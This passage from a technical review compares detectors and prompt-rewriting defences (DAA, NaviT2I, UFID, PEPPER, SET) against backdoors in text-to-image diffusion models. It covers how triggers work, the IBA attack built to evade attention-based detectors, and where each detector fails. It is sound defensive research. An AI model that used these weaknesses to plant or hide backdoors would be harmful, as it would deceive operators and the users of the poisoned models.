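ΔIᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t+1) − Mᵢ(t)‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm that T2IShield also uses. It then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from the change of the end-of-sequence token, which is number L, and adds up the differences over a few steps:

DAA-I = Σ_{j=t}^{t+s} [ ΔI_L(j) − (1/(L−1)) Σ_{i<L} ΔIᵢ(j) ]

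Wang and colleagues start at step t = 3 with a span of s = 2, and flag the prompt if the total is 0.00048 or less. Suppose the end-of-sequence map changes by 0.012, 0.010 and 0.009 over three steps, while the other maps change by 0.009, 0.009 and 0.008 on average. The total is 0.005, so the prompt passes. If the end-of-sequence map instead changes by 0.007, 0.008 and 0.008, the total is −0.003 and the detector flags the prompt.

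DAA-S, the second variant, also takes account of how the maps resemble one another. At each step it builds a graph with one node per token and connects every pair. The weight of a connection depends on the distance d between the two maps:

Wᵢⱼ = (d_max − dᵢⱼ) / (d_max − d_min), with dᵢⱼ = ‖Mᵢ − Mⱼ‖_F

so the most similar pair of maps has a weight of 1 and the least similar pair a weight of 0. Each token also has a state, a single number xᵢ that changes over time. Written out for one token, the equation is

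dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term pulls the state towards zero because γᵢ is negative (−10 for the end-of-sequence token and −1 for the others). The second term pulls it towards the states of tokens with similar maps, with a strength c that Wang and colleagues set to 1. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and computes the same kind of total as DAA-I, using the change in xᵢ instead of the change in the map. Its window starts at step 1 with a span of 5, and its threshold is 0.00150.

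Wang and colleagues prove that the states always settle, but not that attention in a diffusion model obeys this equation. The equation is a hand-made way of condensing the maps into one number, and the evidence for it is the test results. Those results hardly depend on γ for the end-of-sequence token (average AUROC stays near 87% from −0.5 to −15), but they depend heavily on the window. On the training prompts, DAA-S reached an F1 of 83% with the chosen window and 0.03% when the window started at step 3 with a span of 3.

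The tests used six backdoors for each of five attacks, four for fitting and two for testing. The benign prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger removed. Each cell gives AUROC and then F1, in percent.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 100.0 / 96.9 | 88.9 / 80.0 | 57.1 / 7.8 | 94.1 / 0.7 | 59.9 / 22.2 | 80.0 / 41.5 |
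| T2IShield, covariance | 99.6 / 97.6 | 95.8 / 88.0 | 64.5 / 1.7 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 50.3 / 0.0 | 78.3 / 37.5 |
| DAA-I | 98.1 / 95.7 | 99.2 / 95.2 | 78.1 / 75.3 | 95.1 / 56.7 | 60.4 / 50.0 | 86.2 / 74.6 |
| DAA-S | 99.8 / 99.0 | 99.5 / 96.5 | 80.2 / 74.8 | 97.5 / 66.7 | 61.3 / 60.5 | 87.7 / 79.5 |

DAA-S has almost double the norm detector's average F1, but its average AUROC is less than eight points higher. AUROC is the fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues set DAA's thresholds on examples of all five attacks and left the norm detector at its old threshold of 2.5. On IBA, for example, the norm detector's scores separate triggered prompts from benign ones very well (94.1% AUROC), but nearly all the triggered prompts fall on the wrong side of 2.5.

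On a balanced test, even a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 66.7%, because its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. DAA-S does no better than that on IBA and does worse on BadT2I, where its AUROC is also not far above chance. The real improvement is on EvilEdit, where the best score rises from 64.5% to 80.2%.

DAA is also much faster than T2IShield. DAA-I needs five denoising steps and DAA-S six, so an operator can refuse a prompt without generating the rest of the image. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41, compared with about 3.2 seconds for either T2IShield detector. Like T2IShield, DAA requires access to the U-Net's attention maps.

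Wang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector with a version of EvilEdit that leaves the end-of-sequence token out of its edit. The AUROC of DAA-S fell only from 86.0% to 82.8%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. This is encouraging, but it is a single test using a variant of an attack that DAA already detected with only moderate success.

### NaviT2I: hiding one word at a time

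T2IShield assumes that once a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt hardly affects the output. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "trigger dominance". It is false for BadT2I, an attack created by a team that Zhai led.

To test it, Zhai and colleagues replaced single tokens with padding and measured how much the model's internal activity changed. They first used a crude measure, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level, averaged over 500 prompts. Replacing an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the activity in Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion models, as expected under trigger dominance. It did change the activity in BadT2I and EvilEdit models, because the ordinary words still shape most of the picture. Replacing the trigger caused an unusually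 large change in all four, mostly in the early steps.

Zhai and colleagues support the choice of early steps with a theorem about a perfectly trained model. If no image makes any caption certain or impossible, the model's noise predictions under two different prompts c and c′ differ by at most

‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O( (1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ_t²)) )

where σ_t² measures the noise left in the image, and α how far the caption probabilities stay from 0 and 1. With σ_t² = 1 the exponential factor is 0.61. With σ_t² = 0.1 it is 0.007. When little noise remains, the image itself reveals what the noise is, and the prompt adds almost nothing.

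Their second piece of evidence is more persuasive, because real models are not perfectly trained. They switched prompts partway through a 50-step generation, from triggered to benign or the other way round. The final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps. Hertz and colleagues had likewise found that the early steps determine an image's structure.

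NaviT2I, the resulting detector, therefore runs only the first denoising step, in the following way.

1. It runs the step with the full prompt c, and then once more for each content word, with that word replaced by padding. It skips stopwords such as "the" and "of", on the grounds that words so common make poor triggers.
2. For each masked version cₖ it compares the U-Net's activations with those of the full prompt. In an attention layer or other linear layer it takes the average absolute difference between the outputs. In a convolutional layer it first averages each channel over the image. The sum over the layers is δ(c, cₖ).
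3. It divides this by the distance between the two encoded prompts, Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖τ(c) − τ(cₖ)‖₂, so that a word doesn't look suspicious merely because it carries a lot of meaning.
4. It divides the largest Vₖ by the mean of those below the 75th percentile. The result is the prompt's suspicion score.

If a prompt has six content tokens with values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the 75th percentile is about 1.18. The mean therefore covers only the first four values and equals 1.0, which gives a score of 3.0. If the last value were 1.3 instead, the score would be 1.3.

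NaviT2I sets its threshold without any triggered prompts. The defender scores a small set of benign prompts, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and flags anything more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. This improves on T2IShield, whose threshold depends on knowing the attack. But 11.5% of a normal distribution lies above NaviT2I's threshold, so the rule wrongly flags roughly one in nine benign prompts. A defender can reduce these false alarms by raising the multiple, but will then miss more triggers.

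The next table shows results on 1,000 captions per attack, half of which contain a trigger. The personalisation attack teaches the model to draw a Chow Chow, a breed of dog, when the prompt contains a marked form of "car". All figures are percentages, and the first three numeric columns are AUROC.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I | NaviT2I accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
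| Rickrolling, target prompt | whole scene | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 | 91.2 |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | style | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 91.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, one token | whole picture | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| VillanDiffusion, two tokens | whole picture | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| BadT2I, one token | patch | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| BadT2I, sentence | patch | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 | 79.2 |
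| Personalisation | object | 68.5 | 64.0 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| EvilEdit | object | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |
| **Average** | | 78.0 | 69.3 | 96.3 | 89.3 |

The detector's scores are excellent, but its decisions are somewhat less accurate. For Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, an AUROC of 99.9% means that the scores of benign and backdoored prompts hardly overlap, yet the detector misjudged 88 of the 1,000 prompts. If all 88 were false alarms, it would have flagged 17.6% of the benign prompts. EvilEdit is still the hardest attack to detect, with more than a quarter of the decisions wrong.

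NaviT2I can often detect triggers made of several tokens. Attackers usually make such a backdoor respond only when all the tokens are present, because otherwise ordinary prompts would set it off. Hiding either word of "beautiful cat" therefore disables the trigger and produces the jump in activity that NaviT2I looks for. T2IShield's binary search fails on these triggers because they need every token.

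A trigger with no particular location in the prompt is a harder test for NaviT2I. Zhai and colleagues tried to build one by training BadT2I to respond to a biblical style of writing, but the backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and was also triggered by 16.3% of benign prompts. They suspect that a U-Net cannot easily pick up such features through cross-attention. IBA avoids this difficulty by placing its backdoor in the text encoder, where sentence structure is much easier to recognise. Zhai and colleagues did not test NaviT2I against IBA, but they did train another backdoor to keep the change in activations small, and report that NaviT2I still worked against it.

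NaviT2I needs seven passes through the U-Net to check a caption with six content tokens, while generating an image takes 50. On an RTX 3090 the check took 1.24 seconds per prompt, against 7.45 seconds for T2IShield's norm detector. Longer prompts need more passes, reaching 50 at 49 content tokens. NaviT2I requires full access to the model's internal values but does not require a particular architecture. T2IShield cannot run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. On that model, NaviT2I detected Rickrolling's target-prompt attack with an AUROC of 99.9% and Rickrolling's style attack with an AUROC of 82.8%.

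These tests do not include DAA, and the two detectors' scores from separate papers are not comparable because the tests differ. For example, the BadT2I backdoors in Wang and colleagues' tests replaced an object, whereas the ones here add a patch.

### UFID: comparing finished pictures

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for the black-box setting, in which the defender sees only inputs and outputs. Its causal analysis treats the backdoor as a confounder that opens a second path from the input to the target image, and this path stays intact when the input changes slightly. The idea also covers models that take no prompt and hide the trigger in their starting noise, where the small changes are extra random noise.

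UFID makes several slightly different versions of a text prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures the similarity of every pair of pictures. It treats the pictures as nodes in a graph, with connections weighted by similarity, and uses the graph's density as the suspicion score. This is in effect the average similarity over all pairs. The score should be low for a benign prompt, because the pictures vary, and is high if a trigger forces the same picture every time. UFID sets its threshold using only benign prompts. In their tests, Wang and colleagues generated 15 pictures per prompt, compared them with CLIP, and set the threshold at 0.776 after scoring 3,000 benign prompts.

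UFID measures how much of the picture stays the same across generations, so a backdoor that controls only a small part of the picture has little effect on the score. If a defender generates four pictures, there are six pairs to compare. With a VillanDiffusion trigger, all four pictures show the attacker's fixed image, and every similarity is close to 1. If the trigger only turns a cat into a zebra, the pictures show a zebra on a sofa, a zebra by a window and so on. All four contain the target, but they differ from one another as much as four pictures of a cat would, so the density is ordinary.

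*BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), distinguishes five kinds of target: a fixed image, a patch, an added object, a replaced object and a style. Only a fixed image makes all the pictures alike. The benchmark also scores attacks on how well the backdoored model preserves the rest of the prompt's content. By that standard, the best attacks are the ones UFID is least able to detect.

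Guan and colleagues report strong detection and fast running times, both on models that take prompts and on models that don't. Tests by other teams are less favourable. Zhai and colleagues measured AUROCs of 95.7% and 99.9% on VillanDiffusion, but 42.7% on EvilEdit and 47.6% on BadT2I's one-token trigger, both slightly worse than chance. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap, with AUROCs of 99.4% on VillanDiffusion and 53.1% on EvilEdit.

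Wang and colleagues measured 98.3% on Rickrolling, while Zhai and colleagues measured 72.9%. One difference is that Zhai and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt instead of 15, which gives a noisier average. Rickrolling is also a borderline case because its trigger replaces the prompt with a hidden one, such as a request for a lightning strike, so the pictures share a subject without being identical. The trigger is a single character, so some of the small changes to the prompt may destroy it.

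UFID's threshold can be wrong even when its scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones well. Wang and colleagues found an F1 of only 65.7% on VillanDiffusion, despite an AUROC of 99.4%. The backdoored models had been fine-tuned on portraits, but the threshold came from a general collection of prompts. Portraits resemble one another with or without a trigger, which may explain the mismatch.

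Because UFID works with only black-box access, it has to generate several complete pictures to judge one prompt. It took 33.0 seconds per prompt with four pictures on the RTX 3090, and 47.2 seconds with 15 on the faster RTX 4090. A customer who pays per image would pay for all of them. Newer models may also react too strongly to small changes in wording for the method to work. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Zhai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 48.3% even for Rickrolling's target-prompt attack.

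### Breaking a trigger without finding it

A defender can also neutralise a trigger without knowing whether there is one, by rewording every prompt before the model receives it. This may remove a trigger that depends on exact characters or words. The defender needs no access to the weights and no detection threshold, and no requests are refused because of false alarms. But rewording also changes benign prompts, and the backdoor stays in the model. The operator doesn't learn that an attack took place either, and so has no trigger to pass on to a removal method.

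Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested a simple version, textual perturbation. Their program can make the following changes, in this order:

- It replaces foreign look-alike characters with the Latin letters they resemble, using a dictionary.
- It replaces words with synonyms, or translates them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
- It deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

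The first change alone defeats the usual Rickrolling triggers without harming English prompts. The other changes are for triggers made of ordinary letters.

Chew and colleagues tested the program on two triggers for each of three attacks: Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and one that uses Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new word from a handful of pictures. Without a defence, all six triggers worked at least 99% of the time. Textual perturbation reduced the ASR to zero for Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, to 28% for VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger, and to 30% for its "mignneko" trigger.

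They explain the result with maps of the encoder's vectors. Textual Inversion moves the vector for "beautiful car" towards the one for the target dog but doesn't move those for neighbouring phrases such as "beautiful automobile", so a small change of wording is enough to avoid the backdoor. For VillanDiffusion, which leaves the encoder unchanged, they use attention maps, which show that the trigger no longer dominates the picture once its spelling has changed.

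The experiment makes the method look better because Chew and colleagues chose separate settings for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. Against "latte coffee", they let the program alter every word with no limit on the change in meaning. For Rickrolling, they changed half the words and kept the replacements close to the originals. They consider a single set of settings feasible but left finding one to later work.

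The other feature is the measure of quality, FID, which fell in all six cases, from 29–42 to 23–31. Taken literally, this means that misspelt prompts gave more realistic pictures. All the captions in that measurement described faces, so a damaged word had little chance to change the subject. FID also compares sets of pictures without checking each picture against its prompt, so a good picture of a car counts as good even if the user asked for a cat.

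Later tests found that textual perturbation harms picture quality much more than earlier tests had shown. *Trigger without Trace*, a 2025 paper that introduces another attack, reports that the method stops triggers well but greatly degrades the pictures from benign prompts. The method's creators reached a similar conclusion a year later. On an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen", textual perturbation left an ASR of 63% measured with CLIP and 32% measured with GPT-4o, and it raised FID from 12 to 85. Random edits can turn "cat" into "car" and "pen" into "pan", which changes what the user asked for, and they still often fail to break the trigger.

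### PEPPER: different words for the same picture

Those later figures come from *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces random edits with a language model's rewriting. The method starts from a finding that does not fit well with their earlier explanation. In an EvilEdit model with the trigger "beautiful cat", the phrase "pretty neko" still produced the attacker's zebra. The backdoor had spread to neighbouring phrases, so using a synonym did not avoid it. In the test with "mb pen", replacing every word with a synonym left the ASR at 100%, as did asking a language model for a plain paraphrase.

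PEPPER therefore uses GPT-4.1 to replace words with others that differ in meaning but look the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". Chew and colleagues took this idea from attackers, who get around a filter that blocks "blood" by asking for "watermelon juice". PEPPER also has GPT-4.1 lengthen the prompt slightly with small details that fit the scene.

The extra length weakens some triggers because all tokens share a fixed total of attention. If the weights were equal, each of M tokens would receive 1/M, but softmax gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, so length dilutes a weak trigger far more than a strong one. Suppose a trigger has a scaled score of 3 and all other tokens have 0. The trigger receives 83% of the weight with four other tokens and 33% with forty. If the attack has given the trigger a score of 6, the figures are 99% and 91%.

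The undefended models fit this pattern. Chew and colleagues tested short prompts, "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long ones, an ordinary caption with the trigger added. Without any defence, EvilEdit's ASR was 100% on short prompts but 2% or less on long ones, whereas "latte coffee" worked equally well on both. The table shows how ASR changed when they added PEPPER. They used CLIP to check whether each picture contained the target.

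| Attack and trigger | ASR, long prompts (%) | FID, long prompts | ASR, short prompts (%) | FID, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, first character | 50 → 0 | 23.4 → 31.8 | 100 → 0 | 12.7 → 27.0 |
| Rickrolling, second character | 67 → 0 | 23.4 → 31.8 | 100 → 0 | 12.7 → 27.0 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100 → 81 | 27.2 → 35.8 | 97 → 100 | 26.6 → 32.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43 → 3 | 28.7 → 36.4 | 56 → 0 | 26.7 → 34.7 |
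| VillanDiffusion, placeholder "V" | 50 → 17 | 32.4 → 42.9 | 100 → 10 | 79.9 → 74.8 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 30 → 0 | 22.7 → 32.1 | 100 → 0 | 13.4 → 33.5 |
| Textual Inversion, placeholder "V" | 21 → 0 | 22.9 → 32.4 | 100 → 1 | 12.0 → 36.3 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 2 → 3 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 100 → 32 | 21.6 → 50.4 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 0 → 1 | 24.0 → 32.5 | 100 → 1 | 12.1 → 38.0 |

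PEPPER works best on Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, which act on the encoded text. The two EvilEdit results on long prompts don't test the defence, because the attack had already failed without it. On short prompts, PEPPER almost always stopped the trigger "mb pen" from working, but "beautiful cat" still worked about a third of the time.

The failure on "latte coffee" is more damaging, because Chew and colleagues use that phrase to illustrate how PEPPER escapes a trigger. One of their rewritten prompts asks for a creamy, caramel-coloured drink of steamed milk. That is a fair description of a latte, but it may be too close to the original phrase, because the VillanDiffusion backdoor can affect a wide range of phrases around the trigger. A rewrite has to stay close enough to coffee to produce a picture of coffee, and in this model that seems to be close enough to activate the backdoor.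 PEPPER cannot detect when a rewrite has failed.

The table shows that PEPPER reduced image quality as measured by FID, which rose by between 8 and 10 points on long prompts and more than doubled on short ones for six of the nine triggers. Chew and colleagues attribute most of the rise to small differences of style, since a short prompt leaves the setting and lighting open and PEPPER fills them in. This is a reasonable explanation for the rise in FID, but a user may care about those choices. Chew and colleagues did not measure how well the pictures matched the original prompts. Three people checked 200 of the pictures, but only to decide whether the attacker's target was present.

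The published rewrites suggest that PEPPER's fidelity to the original prompt varies a good deal. "A photo of beautiful car" became a request for a metallic chariot with glossy paint, parked on a city street. "A photo of sks", where "sks" is a meaningless trigger, became a request for a collection of sporting rifles on a workbench, apparently because the language model associated "sks" with the SKS rifle. This counts as a success because the attacker's target didn't appear, but hardly any users would want the resulting image. PEPPER would also replace a new word that someone had taught the model for their own dog or product with a guess.

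PEPPER can use a small open model instead of a large proprietary one. With Qwen3-8B, which a defender can run locally, ASR on long prompts was 10% or less for seven of the nine triggers, 24% for VillanDiffusion's placeholder and 74% for "latte coffee".

Because its output is an ordinary prompt, PEPPER can also run in front of a detector. UFID is well suited to this because it does well on the VillanDiffusion backdoors that survive rewriting. Together they reduced the ASR of "latte coffee" on long prompts from 81% to 9%. On short prompts, Chew and colleagues report an ASR of zero for every trigger when the pictures are evaluated with GPT-4o, but "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30% of the time when they were evaluated with CLIP. Like its two parts, the combination needs only black-box access, but each prompt requires a rewrite and several complete pictures, and UFID can still refuse a harmless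 request.

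## SET: detecting triggered prompts by scaling attention

SET, short for Scaling Exposes the Trigger, is a detector from April 2026 that alters the U-Net's attention, whereas T2IShield and DAA only read the attention maps. It makes the attention over the prompt's words much more even than usual, then much more concentrated, and measures how much the output of the attention layers changes each time. Its developers found that these changes differ between triggered and benign prompts, a pattern they call cross-attention scaling response divergence. SET learns which changes are normal from benign prompts alone and flags any prompt whose changes are too unusual.

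*SCALE-UP* (2023) uses a similar test to detect triggered inputs to image classifiers. It multiplies all of an image's pixel values, and a poisoned classifier's predictions then stay more consistent for images with a trigger than for clean ones. SCALE-UP can therefore look only for unusually high consistency, but SET has to treat both unusually weak and unusually strong reactions as suspicious because the direction of the difference depends on the attack.

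### Scaling the scores

SET multiplies a cross-attention layer's scores by a factor λ before the softmax turns them into weights:

R^λ = softmax(λS)V

S is the matrix of scores, QKᵀ/√d, and V is the matrix of values. When λ = 1, the formula gives R, the layer's ordinary output.

A factor below 1 flattens the weights and a factor above 1 sharpens them. In the earlier example of "my new bicycle", one position had scores of 0, 1 and 3 and weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 changes the weights to about 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, so "my" and "new" together get more than half the weight. Multiplying them by 7 gives practically all the weight to "bicycle".

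SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. For each factor λ, denoising step t and layer ℓ, it records how much the output has changed:

δ(t, ℓ, λ) = MSE(R^λ_{t,ℓ}, R_{t,ℓ})

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the two outputs. SET takes these measurements over the first five denoising steps. It uses the cross-attention layers that work on a 16-by-16 grid in the U-Net's down blocks, which shrink the image, and its up blocks, which enlarge it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has five such layers, so each prompt yields 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers.

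During these measurements, SET also scales the scores in the self-attention layers, where image positions attend to one another instead of to the words. It records nothing from these layers. The scaling is meant to spread the disturbance further through the image before it reaches the next cross-attention layer.

If each scaling factor needs its own pass through the U-Net at every step, SET makes six passes per step, including the ordinary one, and 30 per prompt. Generating a whole picture takes 50, so an operator can refuse a prompt before generating the image. Setting up the detector takes longer because the reference measurements have to come from the suspect model itself. Measuring 1,000 benign prompts takes about 30,000 passes for each downloaded model, as many as generating 600 pictures.

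### Fitting a sphere around benign prompts

T2IShield's covariance detector learns from examples of both triggered and benign prompts. SET's defender has no triggered prompts, so SET uses one-class learning, which fits a boundary around examples of a single class and treats anything outside it as an outlier.

1. It standardises each of the 125 numbers, subtracting the benign prompts' mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that a large number doesn't dominate merely because of its scale. The result for prompt x is f̃(x).
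2. A small neural network, the encoder g_θ, turns f̃(x) into a shorter vector. It processes each layer's numbers separately, takes the mean and the standard deviation across the layers, and compresses these further.
3. SET averages the benign prompts' vectors, discards the few that lie farthest from the average, and averages the rest again. This gives a centre c, which then stays fixed.
4. It trains the encoder and a radius R together, so that most benign prompts end up inside a small sphere around c.
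5. It flags a new prompt if ‖g_θ(f̃(x)) − c‖², its squared distance from the centre, is greater than R².

The fourth step minimises what the literature calls the soft-boundary objective:

R² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖g_θ(f̃(xᵢ)) − c‖² − R²)

N is the number of benign prompts. Minimizing the first term keeps the sphere small. The second term penalizes only benign prompts outside the sphere, in proportion to how far outside they are. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, determines the weight of this penalty.

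Suppose five benign prompts have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the centre, and ν is 0.3, so that νN = 1.5. If R² is 10, the sphere contains all five and the objective is 10. If R² is 4, the sphere leaves one out and the objective is 4 + 6/1.5 = 8. If R² is 3, it leaves two out and the objective rises to 3 + 8/1.5 ≈ 8.3. The best of these choices is therefore R² = 4, which excludes only the outlier at 10.

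In this example, 20% of the prompts are outside the sphere, 40% are outside it or exactly on its surface, and ν is between these two shares. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey of these methods, explains that in general ν is an upper limit on the first share and a lower limit on the second. With a thousand prompts, the two shares are usually almost equal, so ν roughly sets the false positive rate, provided later benign prompts resemble the reference set.

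SET requires someone to choose ν by hand, although the paper presents it as an advantage that the radius comes from the benign data and not from a hand-chosen threshold. Choosing ν is much the same decision as choosing how many standard deviations NaviT2I should allow. The real advantage is that neither choice requires a triggered prompt.

### Two tokens and a theorem

The case for scaling is easiest to follow with one image position and two tokens, an example that SET's developers work through in symbols. Let the scores be a and b, the softmax weights p₁ and p₂, and the values two plain numbers, v₁ and v₂. The output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂, and its rate of change at λ = 1 is

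dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

If v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the rate is 0.881 × 0.119 × 2 = 0.210 and its square is about 0.044. Scores of 6 and 0 give weights of 0.998 and 0.002, so the rate is 0.015 and its square is about 0.0002. The first token gets most of the weight in both cases, but the squared rate is about 200 times smaller in the second because that token's weight is already close to 1 and can barely increase.

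The formula also shows why nobody can predict the direction of the difference. When the two scores are equal, the sensitivity is zero, because multiplying them by the same factor leaves them equal. As the scores move apart, the sensitivity rises until the gap is about 1.5 and then falls. A backdoor that strengthens one token can therefore make the output more or less sensitive, depending on the two scores beforehand. A backdoor can also act through v₁ − v₂, by changing what the tokens contribute but not how much attention they receive.

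The theorem extends this to a whole layer. For each class c of prompts, benign or triggered, let D̄_c(λ) be the average squared change in the layer's output. Then, at any one step and layer,

D̄_c(λ) = Γ_c(λ − 1)² + o((λ − 1)²)

Γ_c is the class's average squared sensitivity at λ = 1, and the last term shrinks faster than (λ − 1)² as λ approaches 1. If Γ differs between benign and triggered prompts, the two average curves differ at every λ close enough to 1, except 1 itself.

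The proof approximates the change in a prompt's output near λ = 1 as (λ − 1) times the output's rate of change, so the squared change is about (λ − 1)² times the squared rate. Averaging over a class gives the formula. Subtracting the benign formula from the triggered one leaves (Γ_triggered − Γ_benign)(λ − 1)² plus a remainder, which is too small to cancel the first term when λ is close to 1. The proof also assumes that the derivatives have finite averages, a mild condition because the softmax is smooth.

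This argument depends on Γ differing between the two classes, which the theorem assumes, as SET's developers acknowledge. Only experiments can show whether backdoors change the sensitivity, which is what a defender wants to know. The developers first present plots for Rickrolling and IBA, in which benign and triggered prompts follow visibly different curves.

A difference in averages is also not enough for a usable detector. Suppose benign prompts have sensitivities spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.09, and triggered prompts between 0.02 and 0.10. The averages differ, so the theorem applies, but ranking prompts by sensitivity would give an AUROC of only 62%.

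The factors that SET uses are nowhere near 1, either. The table gives the two-token outputs at those factors.

| Factor | Output, scores 2 and 0 | Squared change | Output, scores 6 and 0 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | – | 0.998 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.080 | 0.769 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.646 | 0.055 | 0.858 | 0.019 |
| 7, 10 or 20 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 1.000 | 0.000006 |

For a factor of 20 and scores of 2 and 0, the theorem's leading term predicts a squared change of 0.044 × 19² = 15.9. The true value is 0.014, and it can't exceed 1 because the output always lies between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.2, the two cases have squared changes of 0.080 and 0.052, although their squared rates at λ = 1 differ about 200-fold. SET's developers accept that the theorem is local and describe the wide range of factors as a practical way to strengthen the signal. The theorem makes it plausible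 that scaling could reveal triggered prompts, but the evidence that SET works comes from its test results.

### Results on the five attacks

The developers tested SET on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs with one-sentence descriptions written by people. For Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, they drew 1,000 captions and put the trigger into half of them. They compared SET with both T2IShield detectors, both versions of DAA, NaviT2I and UFID. Each margin below is the difference in percentage points between SET and the best other detector on that attack. The last row compares SET with DAA-S, which had the best average of the other detectors.

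| Attack | SET's AUROC (%) | Margin | SET's accuracy (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6 | −0.3 | 97.9 | −0.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6 | −0.3 | 96.9 | −2.9 |
| BadT2I | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.3 | +1.3 |
| EvilEdit | 83.4 | +4.3 | 65.1 | −8.0 |
| IBA | 92.9 | +14.6 | 64.9 | +12.8 |
| **Average** | **95.1** | **+9.1** | **84.8** | **+6.5** |

SET's strength is its consistency across attacks. On each of the three easier attacks, some other detector does about as well, but no other detector does well on all three and also handles IBA. SET's average lead in AUROC is 9.1 points, which would shrink to 3.7 if a defender could pick the best rival for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that, so the 9.1-point lead is the relevant figure.

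The most interesting result is on the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), which was designed to escape detection. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Trigger without Trace*, describes how IBA's training keeps the attention maps of triggered prompts statistically close to those of benign ones. In that paper's tests, over 98% of IBA's triggered prompts got past T2IShield's two detectors and UFID. SET's AUROC of 92.9% on IBA suggests that the attack makes the maps look normal but doesn't hide how they react when SET scales the attention scores. An attacker who knew about SET might try to hide that reaction too, and none of the five attacks in this test was designed with SET in mind.

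### Good ranking, poor decisions

SET's accuracy on IBA is only 64.9%, even though its AUROC is 92.9%. The two can differ this much because AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, while accuracy also depends on the sphere's radius, R. For example, five benign prompts might have squared distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five triggered ones 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12. The triggered prompt is farther out in 24 of the 25 pairs of one benign and one triggered prompt, so the AUROC is 96%. If R² is 10, the detector flags only one of the five triggered prompts and its accuracy is 60%, whereas an R² of 6.5 would raise the accuracy to 90%.

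A sphere can easily be too large in this way. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows an example in which the sphere learned by the standard method encloses a large empty space as well as the normal data. Shrinking the sphere would exclude many normal examples, because they do not form a ball. Triggered prompts that fall in such a space are farther from the centre than most benign ones but are still classified as benign.

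SET probably misses about two thirds of the triggered prompts in the two hardest attacks, IBA and EvilEdit, judging by its published accuracy. Its 64.9% accuracy on IBA means 351 mistakes on a balanced test of 1,000 prompts. These are unlikely to be all false alarms, because SET would then have flagged 70% of benign prompts, far more than it did with other attacks. With BadT2I it made seven mistakes in total, so it flagged at most 1.4% of benign prompts. The corresponding limits are 4.2% for Rickrolling and 6.2% for VillanDiffusion. If its false positive rate on IBA was also between zero and 6%, SET caught only 30% to 36% of the triggered prompts. The same calculation gives almost the same range for EvilEdit.

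A better threshold would help considerably. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 92.9% would allow an accuracy of about 85%. But finding that threshold requires examples of the attack. A defender with only benign prompts can shrink the sphere and accept more false alarms, but won't know how many more triggers this will catch.

### Cats in the EvilEdit test

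The EvilEdit trigger is "beautiful cat", so it only makes sense in prompts about cats. To test it, SET's developers collected 500 prompts containing the word "cat" and changed them, for example by replacing "cat" with "beautiful cat". They used 500 random captions for the benign half, so the triggered prompts are all about cats while the benign ones can be about anything.

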